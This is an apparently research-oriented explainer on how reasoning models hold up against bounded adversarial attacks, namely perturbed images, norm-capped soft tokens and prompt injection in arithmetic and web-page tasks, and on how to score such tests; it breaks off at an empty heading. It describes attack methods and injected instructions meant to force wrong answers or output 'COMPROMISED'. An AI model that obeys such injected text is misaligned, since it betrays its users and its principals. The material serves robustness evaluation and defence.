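# Adversarial Robustness of Reasoning Models to Bounded Input Perturbations as Test-Time Compute Increases

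## Background: small attacks on inputs and models that reason longer

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its input to make it fail. These alterations, called adversarial perturbations, can be too small for a person to see, and after more than a decade of work researchers still have no reliable defence against them. Reasoning models are language models that write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and they can reason more or less on request. Since 2025, several groups have tried to measure whether longer reasoning makes these models harder to mislead, and whether attackers can cancel the gain by also putting in more effort.

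### How a small change misleads a model

In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a photograph of a panda to GoogLeNet, an image classifier, which labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then moved every colour value up or down by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the new picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though a person sees no difference between the two.

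What matters is the choice of up or down at each point, and this choice comes from the gradient. A neural network is a long differentiable formula whose constants, the weights, come from training. During training, a program computes how the loss (a measure of how badly the output fits the right answer) would change if each weight moved slightly, and then moves the weights so that the loss falls. The same calculation works on the input. An attacker holds the weights still, computes for each colour value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss, and moves it in the harmful direction by the full amount allowed:

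$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the weights, J the loss, and ε the limit on how much any colour value may change. This version needs only one gradient computation. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the stronger and now standard version, takes many smaller steps and brings the image back within the limit after each one.

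Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect as many small changes adding up. Much of what a network does is multiply each input value by a weight and add up the products. If there are n input values and the weights have average size m, then changing every value by ε, in the same direction as its weight's sign, moves the sum by εmn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with ε at 0.007 the sum moves by about 1,050m. If the weights are all of similar size, random noise of the same size as the attack would typically move the sum by about 3m, because most of the changes cancel out. Real networks are not linear, but on this account they are close enough for the attack to work.

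An attacker needs the model's weights to compute this gradient and mount a white-box attack. Without them, an attacker can use a transfer attack, which optimises the image on other models and then tries it on the target. This often works because different networks tend to misclassify the same altered images.

### Embeddings, chains of thought and image encoders

Small gradient steps are hard to apply to text because a word cannot be changed slightly. Software first cuts a sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the language model replaces each token with its embedding, a fixed vector of numbers, often thousands of them. Everything after that is arithmetic on these vectors, so the gradient with respect to an embedding exists. But a small step along it nearly always produces a vector that belongs to no token, and an attacker who can only type cannot enter that vector. For this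 reason, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe gradient-guided search over text as extremely inefficient and close to random search. An attacker who can write vectors directly into the model can put one where a token's embedding would go and optimise it by gradient descent. Such a vector is called a soft token.

Language models produce text one token at a time, so longer text takes more computation. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. This working is called the chain of thought, and the computation the model uses on a single query is its test-time compute ("inference-time compute" in many papers). *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) includes a chain of thought written under attack. The prompt contained the problem 66 × 53 and an instruction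 to ignore a marked block of text. The attacker had filled the block with 22 multiplication problems, each followed by the answer 42. The chain of thought went over the prompt and raised the possibility of answering 42. It then returned to the instruction to ignore the block, did the multiplication in parts and reached 3,498. This suggests that one way longer reasoning could help is by giving the model room to revisit the instruction before it answers.

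A vision-language model (VLM) takes images as well as text. Usually, a separate network called the image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, which the language model receives alongside the word embeddings. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) uses LLaVA-v1.5, an open VLM with a ready-made encoder called CLIP, as its undefended baseline. The language model never receives the pixels, so if a perturbation has pushed the encoder's vectors towards "gibbon", all the reasoning that follows starts from those vectors. Image input also gives attackers an opportunity that text does not, because colour values can move in small steps and anybody can upload a picture, whereas commercial services do not let users submit raw embedding vectors.

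### Adversarial training and its two costs

The most successful defence so far is to train the model on attacked inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits. Their ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images, while a network trained on such images misclassified 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% in two versions.

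Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its usual mathematical form. For N training examples, numbered by i, it comes to this:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\delta_i \in S} \; J(\theta, \, x_i + \delta_i, \, y_i)$$

The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding, for each input x with correct answer y, the perturbation δ in the permitted set S that makes the loss J as large as possible. The outer part is the defender's problem of choosing weights θ that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the examples. In practice, the training program runs PGD on each batch of images to approximate the inner maximum, then updates the weights on the attacked images with their original labels. If the loss were small for every δ in S, no permitted attack could succeed. But PGD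 may not find the maximum, so the guarantee depends on how well it searches. Mądry and colleagues argued that it searches well because, in their experiments, it reached nearly the same loss from 100,000 random starting points around the same image.

The first drawback is the amount of computation required. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the computation for a training iteration with a ten-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary one. They used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes that the best classifiers label almost perfectly when the pictures are unaltered. Their best model took more than 10<sup>21</sup> arithmetic operations to train and kept 74% accuracy under attack, a record at the time. Extrapolating from their curves, they estimated that human-level robustness would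 take about 10<sup>30</sup> operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. The exact figure is unreliable because it comes from extrapolating over nine orders of magnitude, and better methods would change it, but increasing computation alone looks unpromising.

The second problem is harder to solve with more hardware. The formula contains S, so the defender has to know in advance what the attacker may do. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) tested adversarially trained image models against 32 attacks of five types, including elastic distortions and changes to the JPEG encoding, and found that robustness to one type may not carry over to another and sometimes reduces robustness to it. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) uses the term "mutually exclusive perturbations" for pairs of types where resistance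 to one implies weakness to the other. For a language model that reads web pages and e-mail, nobody can write S down. Zaremba and colleagues compare this to a game of whack-a-mole, in which developers train against the known attacks and attackers then find new ones.

### Why attention turned to test-time compute

Making language models larger and training them on more data has reduced most of their weaknesses, but it has not reliably made them more robust. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked classifiers built from language models of very different sizes by adding ten optimised tokens to each input. On film reviews, the attack almost always succeeded against the smallest model but less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was less robust than one with 124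 million. On a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Results are somewhat better in computer vision, where Howe and colleagues note that larger models and more unlabelled data have improved robustness without solving the problem. Nicholas Carlini, a leading researcher in the field, has said that "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere" (quoted by Zaremba and colleagues).

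In January 2025 Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI reported that many kinds of attack on o1-preview and o1-mini, the company's first reasoning models, released in 2024, succeeded less often when the models reasoned for longer. In many cases the success rate fell towards zero. The researchers had not trained the models against these attacks, and they added no defensive prompt except in the image experiments. They only asked for more reasoning, which tends to improve ordinary performance too, whereas most defences reduce it. OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), the post that accompanied the paper, calls the evidence preliminary. The researchers tested few tasks over a limited range of compute, and they left open whether the success rate would tend to zero in every setting. Extra reasoning did not help where the rule the model had to follow was ambiguous.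 Attackers could sometimes make a model reason very little, or waste its reasoning on something irrelevant. In some settings a little more reasoning at first helped the attacker, who wanted the model to return the correct answer plus one, because the model had to be able to solve the problem before it could do so. The researchers also state that these models can be broken and that stronger attacks than theirs may exist.

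Later work has extended and narrowed the claim. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found the same benefit in smaller open models, but also found that more compute reduces robustness when attackers can access the intermediate reasoning. McDonald and colleagues argue that the benefit fades under gradient-based and image attacks unless the model is already somewhat robust. If they are right, test-time compute can strengthen the robustness a model gained in training but cannot replace it.

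### Two budgets on one grid

Any such claim involves both the defender's test-time compute and the attacker's optimisation effort, and either can grow. For soft tokens, the attacker's effort is the number of gradient steps or the number of vectors under the attacker's control. Zaremba and colleagues plot the two quantities on a grid, with the defender's compute on the horizontal axis and the attacker's resources on the vertical axis. Each cell shows the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts at that pair of budgets in which the attacker got the wanted answer. Some cells are grey because too few of the model's responses used that amount of compute.

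Moving right along a row shows the effect of more reasoning against an attacker of fixed strength, and moving up a column shows the effect of more attacker effort against a fixed amount of reasoning. Most of the favourable findings concern rows, where the attacker's success rate falls as reasoning increases. They leave open which side gains when both reasoning and attacker effort increase. To answer that, one has to follow a line of equal success across the grid, such as the line where the attacker succeeds half the time, and see how steeply it climbs.

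Suppose that holding success at one half requires attacker effort A that grows with the defender's compute D as

$$A \propto D^{s}$$

On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope s. When the defender doubles D, the attacker needs 2<sup>s</sup> times as much effort. If both sides double their effort, the attacker gains when s is below 1 and the defender gains when it is above 1. At s = 0.5, for example, the attacker needs only 1.4 times as much effort. Howe and colleagues plotted such lines for adversarial training, a different defence, and found slopes below 1 at every model size on spam detection. Each round of training made the models harder to attack, but the effort needed to attack them grew proportionally more slowly than the effort spent defending them. The lines for larger models were higher, which Howe and colleagues take as a sign that the defence might prevail in the long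 run.

However, the two budgets are not directly comparable. A defender pays for reasoning on every query, while an attacker may optimise a set of soft tokens once and use it on many questions, as Zaremba and colleagues did when they optimised on one set of problems and tested on another. Doubling one budget can therefore cost far more money than doubling the other. Their image results form a single row rather than a grid, because they used ready-made adversarial images and varied only the model's compute.

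### Why test with bounded attacks

Most public concern is about jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce harmful text despite its safety training. They are hard to measure on a grid because the attacker may write anything, which leaves no natural scale of attack strength, and because somebody has to judge whether the reply was really harmful. Zaremba and colleagues met the second problem when they put requests for misuse into the past tense. Asked how people used to plagiarise without detection, a model gave a general account of known methods. The automatic grader counted this as a violation, but the researchers saw nothing illegal in it. More reasoning did not seem to help on such prompts, though with such loose scoring it is hard to tell whether the model's robustness or the grader was at fault.

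A bounded perturbation, one whose size may not exceed a stated limit, avoids both difficulties. A picture of a panda still shows a panda after each colour value changes by 0.007, so the right answer stays fixed and a program can check it. The experimenter can also adjust the attacker's strength by changing ε or the number of steps. Soft tokens need not resemble anything, but they also leave the right answer fixed. The arithmetic question is outside the attacker's span, and the prompt tells the model to disregard that span, so 66 × 53 is still 3,498 whatever the vectors contain. A norm cap, which limits the length of each vector, restricts the attacker as ε does for images.

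Rando and colleagues call resistance to bounded image changes a "necessary" but "not sufficient" condition for robustness. A model that can be fooled by such changes has a real weakness, but one that resists them may still be fooled by a rotated picture or a cleverly worded e-mail. They add that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved. It is therefore still useful for telling better defences from worse ones.

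When images are as small as those in CIFAR-10, an attack on a robust network can change what the image shows, so the original label may no longer be correct. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best model, with changes of up to 8/255 per colour value, and estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label. Human accuracy on the attacked set was near 90%, so a model that scored 90% on it would do about as well as a person.

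## Fixing the attacker's bound, the goal and the score

Two groups can attack the same model with the same algorithm and report very different success rates if one lets the attacker change more of the input or counts success differently. Security researchers therefore write down a threat model before they run experiments. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argue that without one, a claim of robustness is often impossible to refute. The score also needs to be fixed in advance, because changing it can reverse the apparent effect of longer reasoning.

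### What ε allows for one pixel

The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation δ is its largest single entry, ignoring the sign. The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε contains every perturbation whose largest entry is at most ε:

$$S_\varepsilon = \{\, \delta : \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

The limit applies to each colour value separately, so an attacker may change every value of every pixel by the full amount at once. An ordinary image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Papers usually scale these values to run from 0 to 1 and write ε as a fraction with denominator 255, so an ε of 4/255 allows a change of up to four steps in either direction.

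| ε | Share of the full range | A value of 120 can become | Colours available to one pixel | Gap that can open between two equal neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 1.6% | 116 to 124 | 729 | 8 steps |
| 16/255 | 6.3% | 104 to 136 | 35,937 | 32 steps |
| 64/255 | 25.1% | 56 to 184 | 2,146,689 | 128 steps |

The colour counts assume that none of the pixel's three values is so close to 0 or 255 that it can't move by the full allowance in both directions. The last column matters most for what a person sees. Neighbouring pixels can move in opposite directions, so at 64/255 an attacker can take a plain surface and draw an edge across it that has half the contrast between black and white.

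All three sizes appear in tests of reasoning. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 4/255. Attack-Bard, the set of 200 ready-made adversarial images that Zaremba and colleagues showed to a version of o1, uses 16/255. McDonald and colleagues ran their own attacks at 16/255 and 64/255. A result holds only for the bound used in the test. An attack that fools a model at 64/255 is worth knowing about, but it does not refute a developer's claim that the model resists attacks up to 4/255.

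### Soft tokens: limits on size and limits on effort

A soft token has no original that it must stay close to. The attacker puts k vectors into the prompt and may give them any values, so the bound has to limit the vectors themselves:

$$\|v_j\| \le r \quad \text{for } j = 1, \dots, k$$

Here ‖v‖ is the length of a vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and r is the norm cap. Zaremba and colleagues set r to the average length of a real token's embedding and shrank the vectors back to it every few optimisation steps. Without the cap, the vectors grew to more than 1,000 times the ordinary length, and adding more of them soon brought the success rate close to one. The cap is there partly because we could not tell whether reasoning helps if the attacker nearly always succeeded. It does not make the vectors resemble words, since a single capped token that the researchers examined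 was still relatively far from the embeddings of real tokens.

The number of optimisation steps determines how thoroughly the attacker searches the inputs that k and r allow. Carlini and colleagues advise against treating it as a bound, because few realistic attackers could run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. An attack that fails after 100 steps may have missed a successful input within the bound that a longer search could find.

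The grid can still include steps as a measure of the attacker's effort. Suppose an attack needs 50 steps to succeed against a model that reasons briefly and 200 against the same model when it reasons at length. It is useful to know that longer reasoning made the attack take four times as many steps, but this does not show that the model resists attacks within the bound. To show that, the evaluator has to run the attack until further steps make no difference.

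### When the bound is so wide that the answer changes

An attack reveals a fault in the model only if the right answer stays the same. Carlini and colleagues point out that at an ε of 0.5 an attacker can turn any image solid grey, so no model can do better than guess. They also note that noise of only 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, although people can often still read handwritten digits at 0.3. The widest bound in the table, 64/255, is about 0.25. A large photograph may still be recognisable at that bound, but an evaluator would have to check.

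Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this on handwritten digits. They tried to alter 100 digits, within the bound, so that people would read each as a different digit. Their automated method found the most similar training image of another digit, after small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards it. This changed the human label for 21% of the digits at an ε of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. When the researchers altered the digits by hand, the label changed for 26% and 88%.

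They then tested these images on a defence that was mathematically proven to keep the correct label for 87% of test digits under any change up to 0.4. It agreed with people on only 12% of the handmade images, because it kept giving the original label after the image had been changed into a different digit. At a bound this wide, a high robustness score can be a sign that a model is missing real changes to the digit.

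No formula gives a safe ε for every image. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance measure that always agrees with human labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier. The evaluator can instead show a sample of attacked images to people who have not seen the originals and report how many still get their original label. Bartoldson and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The check matters more at 64/255, where McDonald and colleagues found that a successful attack had made a ball look like a cube.

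### What the attacker knows, reuses and wants

A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and how the defence works. For a reasoning model, this should include the prompt and the amount of reasoning. Carlini and colleagues allow the defender to keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract through queries. Fresh randomness meets both conditions, so an attacker may know that the model samples its chain of thought at random without knowing which chain it will write. Resistance to a white-box attacker implies resistance to weaker ones, but the reverse does not hold.

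Transfer tests usually give every model the same prepared inputs. They measure how a model performs against those inputs, which may not have been designed to attack it. Zaremba and colleagues used white-box access for soft tokens and transfer for images, so their two sets of results differ in both access and input type. If reasoning appears to help more in one set than in the other, either difference could be the reason.

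Attacks also differ in whether one perturbation has to work on more than one input. PGD on a photograph normally fits the perturbation to that photograph, whereas the soft tokens that Zaremba and colleagues optimised had to work on unseen problems. This is harder for the attacker, so soft tokens fitted to a single question might still succeed where reusable ones fail. Scoring reusable soft tokens on the problems used to optimise them would overstate how well they generalise.

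The attacker's goal can be any wrong answer or a particular one. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) writes the two as follows, with C for the classifier, y for the correct label and y* for the label that the attacker wants:

$$\text{untargeted: } C(x_{\text{adv}}) \ne y \qquad\qquad \text{targeted: } C(x_{\text{adv}}) = y^*$$

With an untargeted goal, the success rate includes mistakes the model would have made anyway. If the goal is targeted, the attack can fail while the model still gets the question wrong, so a success rate of 10% does not mean the model was right 90% of the time. The optimisation and the scoring can also have different goals. Chen and colleagues push the image towards one chosen wrong answer but stop as soon as the model gives any wrong answer. An untargeted attack should in theory be easier, but Carlini and colleagues report that aiming at each wrong label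 in turn sometimes works better.

### The arithmetic tasks

Zaremba and colleagues used addition problems, multiplication problems and questions from MATH, a collection of harder problems set in words and symbols. Their description and examples use two-digit numbers for addition and multiplication, but some figure captions describe them as four-digit. Anyone repeating the work should first settle the number of digits, because it affects how much reasoning a model needs.

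Every prompt opens with an instruction to ignore the text between the tags BEGIN IGNORE and END IGNORE, and states that this is a top-level directive. This instruction is a security specification, meaning a rule that tells the model to disregard the attacker's part of the input. The attacker's text comes next, between the tags, and may contain anything except the closing tag. The problem follows the closing tag.

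One of their examples asks for 74 + 98, which is 172. The attacker has one of three goals:

- The model answers 42. It can do this without solving the problem.
- The model gives the right answer plus 1, here 173. It has to solve the problem first and then make a trivial change.
- The model gives the right answer times 7, here 1,204. It has to solve the problem and then do a second calculation.

Failure therefore means something different for each goal. If a model with very little reasoning never answers 1,204, it may be resisting the attack or it may be unable to multiply 172 by 7. The goal of 42 avoids that problem, but 42 is the correct sum for 23 of the 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and the evaluator should leave those out. Two-digit multiplication has no such cases, since the smallest product is 100.

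A program can check all three goals, whereas a harmful reply needs a judge, usually another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out what a judge's errors do to the result. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is then

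$$t\,\alpha + f\,(1 - \alpha)$$

In their example, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each system's replies. But the measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two systems.

In studies of reasoning, the two systems could be one model at two levels of compute. A model that has reasoned for longer may write longer or more qualified replies, and the judge may then make different mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier work in which measured attack success fell as replies got longer, and they consider judge errors a plausible reason. Such an effect could be mistaken for a benefit of reasoning. Goals other than arithmetic can also be checked. In another test by Zaremba and colleagues, a model answers a question from a web page that contains planted instructions, and the attacker wants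 it to output "COMPROMISED". Human evaluators agreed with the automatic grader every time.

### Scores and what they leave out

A reasoning model samples its text at random, so the same attack on the same problem may succeed once and fail the next time. Let p_i be the chance that it succeeds on problem i in a single response. Over N problems, success per sample and success in any of n samples are

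$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[\,1 - (1 - p_i)^n\,\right]$$

The chance of at least one success over many responses can be very large even when the chance per response is tiny. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that an attack with a 1% chance per response has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 responses. They found that in a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, the method with a reported success rate of 89% had 392 responses to each request, while the method with a reported rate of 31% had one.

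Average success per sample doesn't show how successes are spread across problems. If an attack always works on a fifth of the problems and never on the rest, the rate is 20%, and more tries break no more problems. If it works one time in five on every problem, the rate is also 20%, but 50 tries will break practically every problem. When Chouldechova and colleagues made the sampling of Llama 2 chat models more random, success per sample stayed at about 20% in most settings, but success in at least one of 49 samples rose. Requests that had almost never succeeded now succeeded occasionally. Longer reasoning might have a similar effect, since it gives each response more room to vary, and a study that reports only the average could miss it.

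*RobustBench* (2020), a benchmark for defended image classifiers, defines robust accuracy as the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Nobody can try every perturbation, so an attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack may lower it. Evaluators who use several attacks should count an input as correct only if the model withstands all of them on that input. If two attacks each fool a model on 40% of the images, and they fool it on different images, each attack alone gives 60% accuracy, but the true figure is at most 20%. Chen and colleagues apply this rule to a fixed set of distracting sentences, counting a problem as correct only if the model answers it correctly with each sentence. For a model that samples its answers, the evaluator also has to decide whether one response, the majority of several, or all of them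 must be correct.

The number of steps to the first success gives more detail than a yes or no, but some runs never succeed. McDonald and colleagues stopped each attack after 100 steps and averaged over 12 settings. For their most heavily defended model at 64/255, the average rose from 25.4 to 63.2 steps when the prompt repeated the security specification five times instead of leaving it out. Their main text does not explain how these averages treat individual runs that failed within 100 steps, which can change the result. For example, all ten attacks might succeed at step 40 when a model reasons briefly, while five succeed at step 20 and five fail within 100 steps when it reasons for longer. The average over successful runs then falls from 40 to 20, which makes the model look weaker even though it now withstands half the attacks. Counting each failure as 100 steps gives an average of 60,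 but the true average could be far higher. Plotting the share of runs that remain unbroken after each step is safer. The median also works if more than half the runs succeed.

The attacker's loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen text:

$$L = -\log P(\text{target text} \mid \text{attacked input})$$

The loss changes smoothly, so it can show progress before any attack has succeeded, but it can also show differences that have no practical effect. In one experiment by McDonald and colleagues, adding a security specification raised the loss after 300 steps from 12.4 to 21.1. If these are totals for the whole target text, its probability fell from about 4 in a million to 7 in ten billion (if they are averages per token, both probabilities are even smaller). With or without the specification, the model would almost never have produced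 that text. The loss also measures only one exact wording, so a model that assigns the target text a low probability might still give an equally harmful answer in other words.

### An invented example

In this invented example, an evaluator attacks a model on 100 arithmetic problems and collects ten responses to each problem with short reasoning and ten with long reasoning. Whenever the attack fails, the model answers correctly. With short reasoning, the attack succeeds in all ten responses on 30 problems and in none on the other 70. With long reasoning, it succeeds in two of the ten responses on 60 problems and in none on the other 40.

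| Score | Short reasoning | Long reasoning | Does longer reasoning help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success per sample | 30% (21 to 39) | 12% (10 to 14) | Yes |
| Attack success in any of ten samples | 30% (21 to 39) | 60% (50 to 70) | No, it doubles the attacker's success |
| Accuracy of the majority answer | 70% (61 to 79) | 100% (96 to 100) | Yes, the model gets everything right |

All three rows correctly describe the same runs. The first matters when an attacker gets a single try, such as one e-mail that an assistant will read once. The second matters when the attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. The third describes a defender who asks ten times and takes the most common answer. For this defender, a plot of accuracy against compute has to count the compute used for all ten responses.

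Every interval except the last is the average over problems plus or minus 1.96 s/√N, where s is the standard deviation between problems and N is 100, the number of problems. Setting N to 1,000, the number of responses, would be wrong because ten responses to the same problem tend to agree, so they carry less information than responses to ten different problems. Treating them as independent would narrow the first interval to 27–33%.

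The last interval uses an exact binomial calculation because the simple formula doesn't work when every problem has the same result. Even with no failures in 100 problems, the true failure rate could be nearly 4%. Claims that an attack's success rate has "fallen to zero" should include such an upper limit.

Repeating an evaluation does not remove this uncertainty. McDonald and colleagues ran 30 evaluations of one reasoning model because Attack-Bard has only 200 images. The repeats average out the randomness in the model's responses, but the 200 images are still a small sample of all possible images. At 60% accuracy, image sampling alone can leave a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points.

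If an evaluator optimises one set of reusable soft tokens and tests it on 500 problems, the result applies only to that set, and another optimisation run might produce a stronger one. Zaremba and colleagues describe the training of two capped tokens as somewhat unstable, so several independent runs would be sensible.

### Comparing two levels of compute on the same inputs

When a model answers the same questions with little reasoning and then with more, the evaluator can compare the answers question by question. McNemar's test does this for right and wrong answers. It ignores the questions whose result stays the same. Let b be the number that go from wrong to right and c the number that go from right to wrong. If extra reasoning made no difference, b and c should be about equal, and the test measures how far apart they are:

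$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c}$$

A value above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05, and a value above 6.63 to one below 0.01. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if reasoning had no effect.

McDonald and colleagues used the test on three versions of the vision-language model LLaVA-v1.5. The original had no adversarial training, FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 had a little and Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 had a lot. Each model classified the 200 Attack-Bard images and their clean originals, first immediately and then after a chain of thought. The table gives accuracy in per cent without and with the chain of thought.

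| Model | Clean images | Attacked images | p-value, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 69.5 → 82.0 | 38.0 → 44.5 | 0.042 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | 61.5 → 71.0 | 56.0 → 65.5 | 0.0046 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | 62.0 → 72.5 | 62.0 → 73.0 | 0.0045 |

With a threshold of 0.01, McDonald and colleagues report a significant benefit on attacked images for the two adversarially trained models but not for the original. They take this as support for their hypothesis that reasoning adds more robustness to models that already have some. But the hypothesis implies that the gains differ from each other, and the researchers tested only whether each gain differs from zero. At the common threshold of 0.05, all three gains would have been significant.

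The published figures are enough for a rough version of the missing test. The p-values fit the formula above if 27 images went from wrong to right and 14 from right to wrong for the original model, against 32 and 13 for FARE. The original model then gains 6.5 points and FARE 9.5, a difference of 3 points, or 6 images. Treating the two gains as independent gives a 95% interval of about −6 to +12 points for this difference. For Delta2 against the original, the difference is 4.5 points, with an interval of about −5 to +14. Both models in each comparison saw the same images, so a proper analysis would compare their changes image by image and might narrow these intervals. The results are consistent with the hypothesis but also with equal gains for all three models, so support for the hypothesis has to come mainly from the other experiments.

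### Clean accuracy at every level of compute

The clean columns matter because reasoning also improves performance on unattacked images. With a chain of thought, FARE gained 9.5 points on both attacked and clean images, so the attack lowered its score by 5.5 points with or without it. For the original model, adding a chain of thought increased the drop from 31.5 to 37.5 points.

Another way to compare them is to divide accuracy on attacked images by accuracy on clean ones. This ratio hardly changed for any of the three models, going from 55% to 54% for the original, from 91% to 92% for FARE, and from 100% to 101% for Delta2. On this measure, the chain of thought made all three models better at recognising pictures without making any of them noticeably less sensitive to the attack. That still helps a user who only wants more correct answers on attacked images. But a claim that reasoning counteracts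 the attack requires the gap or the ratio to improve, and calculating either requires clean accuracy at the same level of compute.

The evaluator therefore needs a clean figure for each level of reasoning, not just one at the model's default setting. For the arithmetic tasks, the evaluator can get these figures by running the same prompts once at each level with nothing between the tags. These runs also show how often the model reaches the attacker's goal by accident, for example when an addition error makes its answer too large by one.

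## Setting and recording how much the model reasons

Every way of raising test-time compute also changes something else, such as the wording of the prompt or the point where the chain of thought stops. Some methods also leave the evaluator unsure how much the model reasoned. Both problems affect how to interpret a plot of robustness against compute.

### Five ways to change the amount of computation

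| Method | What the evaluator sets | What stays the same | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested effort | A level such as low, medium or high | The question and the attack | The length varies between answers, and the developer decides what each level means |
| Budget forcing | A number of reasoning tokens | The question and the attack | Chains stop in mid-thought or go on after inserted words |
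| Chain of thought on or off | An instruction to reason first | The model and the attacked input | The prompt has new wording, and the length is free |
| Several samples and a vote | The number of samples | The typical length of each chain | Chance differences between answers partly cancel out |
| Longer prompt | The amount of added text | The model's output can be as short as before | The added text gets more emphasis |

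Requested effort is often the only reasoning setting available with commercial models. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) used it on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with harmful requests that the model had to piece together from a long text. The share of safe replies was 27.0% at low effort, 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. Going from medium to high effort more than doubled the length of the reasoning, so a plot with three evenly spaced effort labels would hide how much extra reasoning was needed for the final 16-point gain.

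Budget forcing gives much tighter control. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *s1* for a model they had trained on 1,000 worked examples. When the reasoning reaches the limit, the program inserts the marker that ends it, and the model has to answer. If the model generates that marker too early, the program deletes it and adds the word "Wait", and the model continues. In their tests, every run kept to its limit, compared with only 40% when they instead stated a maximum number of tokens in the prompt. Stating a maximum number of steps worked little better, because the model wrote fewer but longer steps and used about as many tokens in total.

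The evaluator needs to control the model's output as it is written, which usually requires an open model. Forcing a model to continue too many times can also send it into repetitive loops. The inserted words matter too. On 198 difficult science questions, Muennighoff and colleagues measured 57.6% accuracy when the model stopped by itself, 55.1% when it was made to continue twice with no added word, and 59.6% when "Wait" was added both times. The last two figures differ by about nine questions, so the gap may be partly chance, but "Wait" is plainly also a hint to check the work.

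In a robustness test, the effect of such a hint could be mistaken for a benefit of longer reasoning. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave three reasoning models a user's personal details and asked whether to share particular ones. They raised the reasoning budget from 175 to 1,050 tokens by inserting phrases such as "But, wait". On average, the models improved by 9.85 percentage points at withholding details they should not share. Two of the models also withheld more details that they should have shared. Green and colleagues suggest that the inserted phrases made the models reconsider and become more cautious about sharing anything. An evaluator can check for this effect by repeating some runs with a neutral phrase and measuring performance on clean inputs at the same budgets.

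Setting the reasoning budget to zero doesn't always stop the model from reasoning either. Green and colleagues tried to switch reasoning off by filling in a finished chain of thought, but the model sometimes started reasoning again after the end marker.

Asking for a chain of thought works on models without special training, as in the LLaVA tests by McDonald and colleagues. But it changes the prompt as well as the amount of reasoning. When Green and colleagues added such an instruction for DeepSeek V3, the proportion of appropriate details it shared fell from 49% to 26%. In a white-box test, an attack optimised for the original prompt may fail on the new one only because the wording has changed, so the evaluator should optimise the attack again for each prompt.

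The effect of voting across several sampled responses depends on how often the attack succeeds in a single response. Suppose it succeeds in 30% of responses to a problem, all other responses are correct, and the responses are independent. The attacker's answer then wins a vote among nine responses only about 10% of the time. If the attack succeeds in 70% of responses, its answer wins about 90% of the time. Voting therefore weakens an attack that usually fails and strengthens one that usually succeeds, while using nine times the compute. Wu and Xiang list the robustness of such parallel methods as an open question.

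A longer prompt, such as one that repeats the security specification several times, adds computation because the model has to process every token, but it doesn't increase how much the model can reason about the problem. Models that reason in hidden vectors need another measure because they may not write any reasoning tokens to count.

### Requested compute and spent compute

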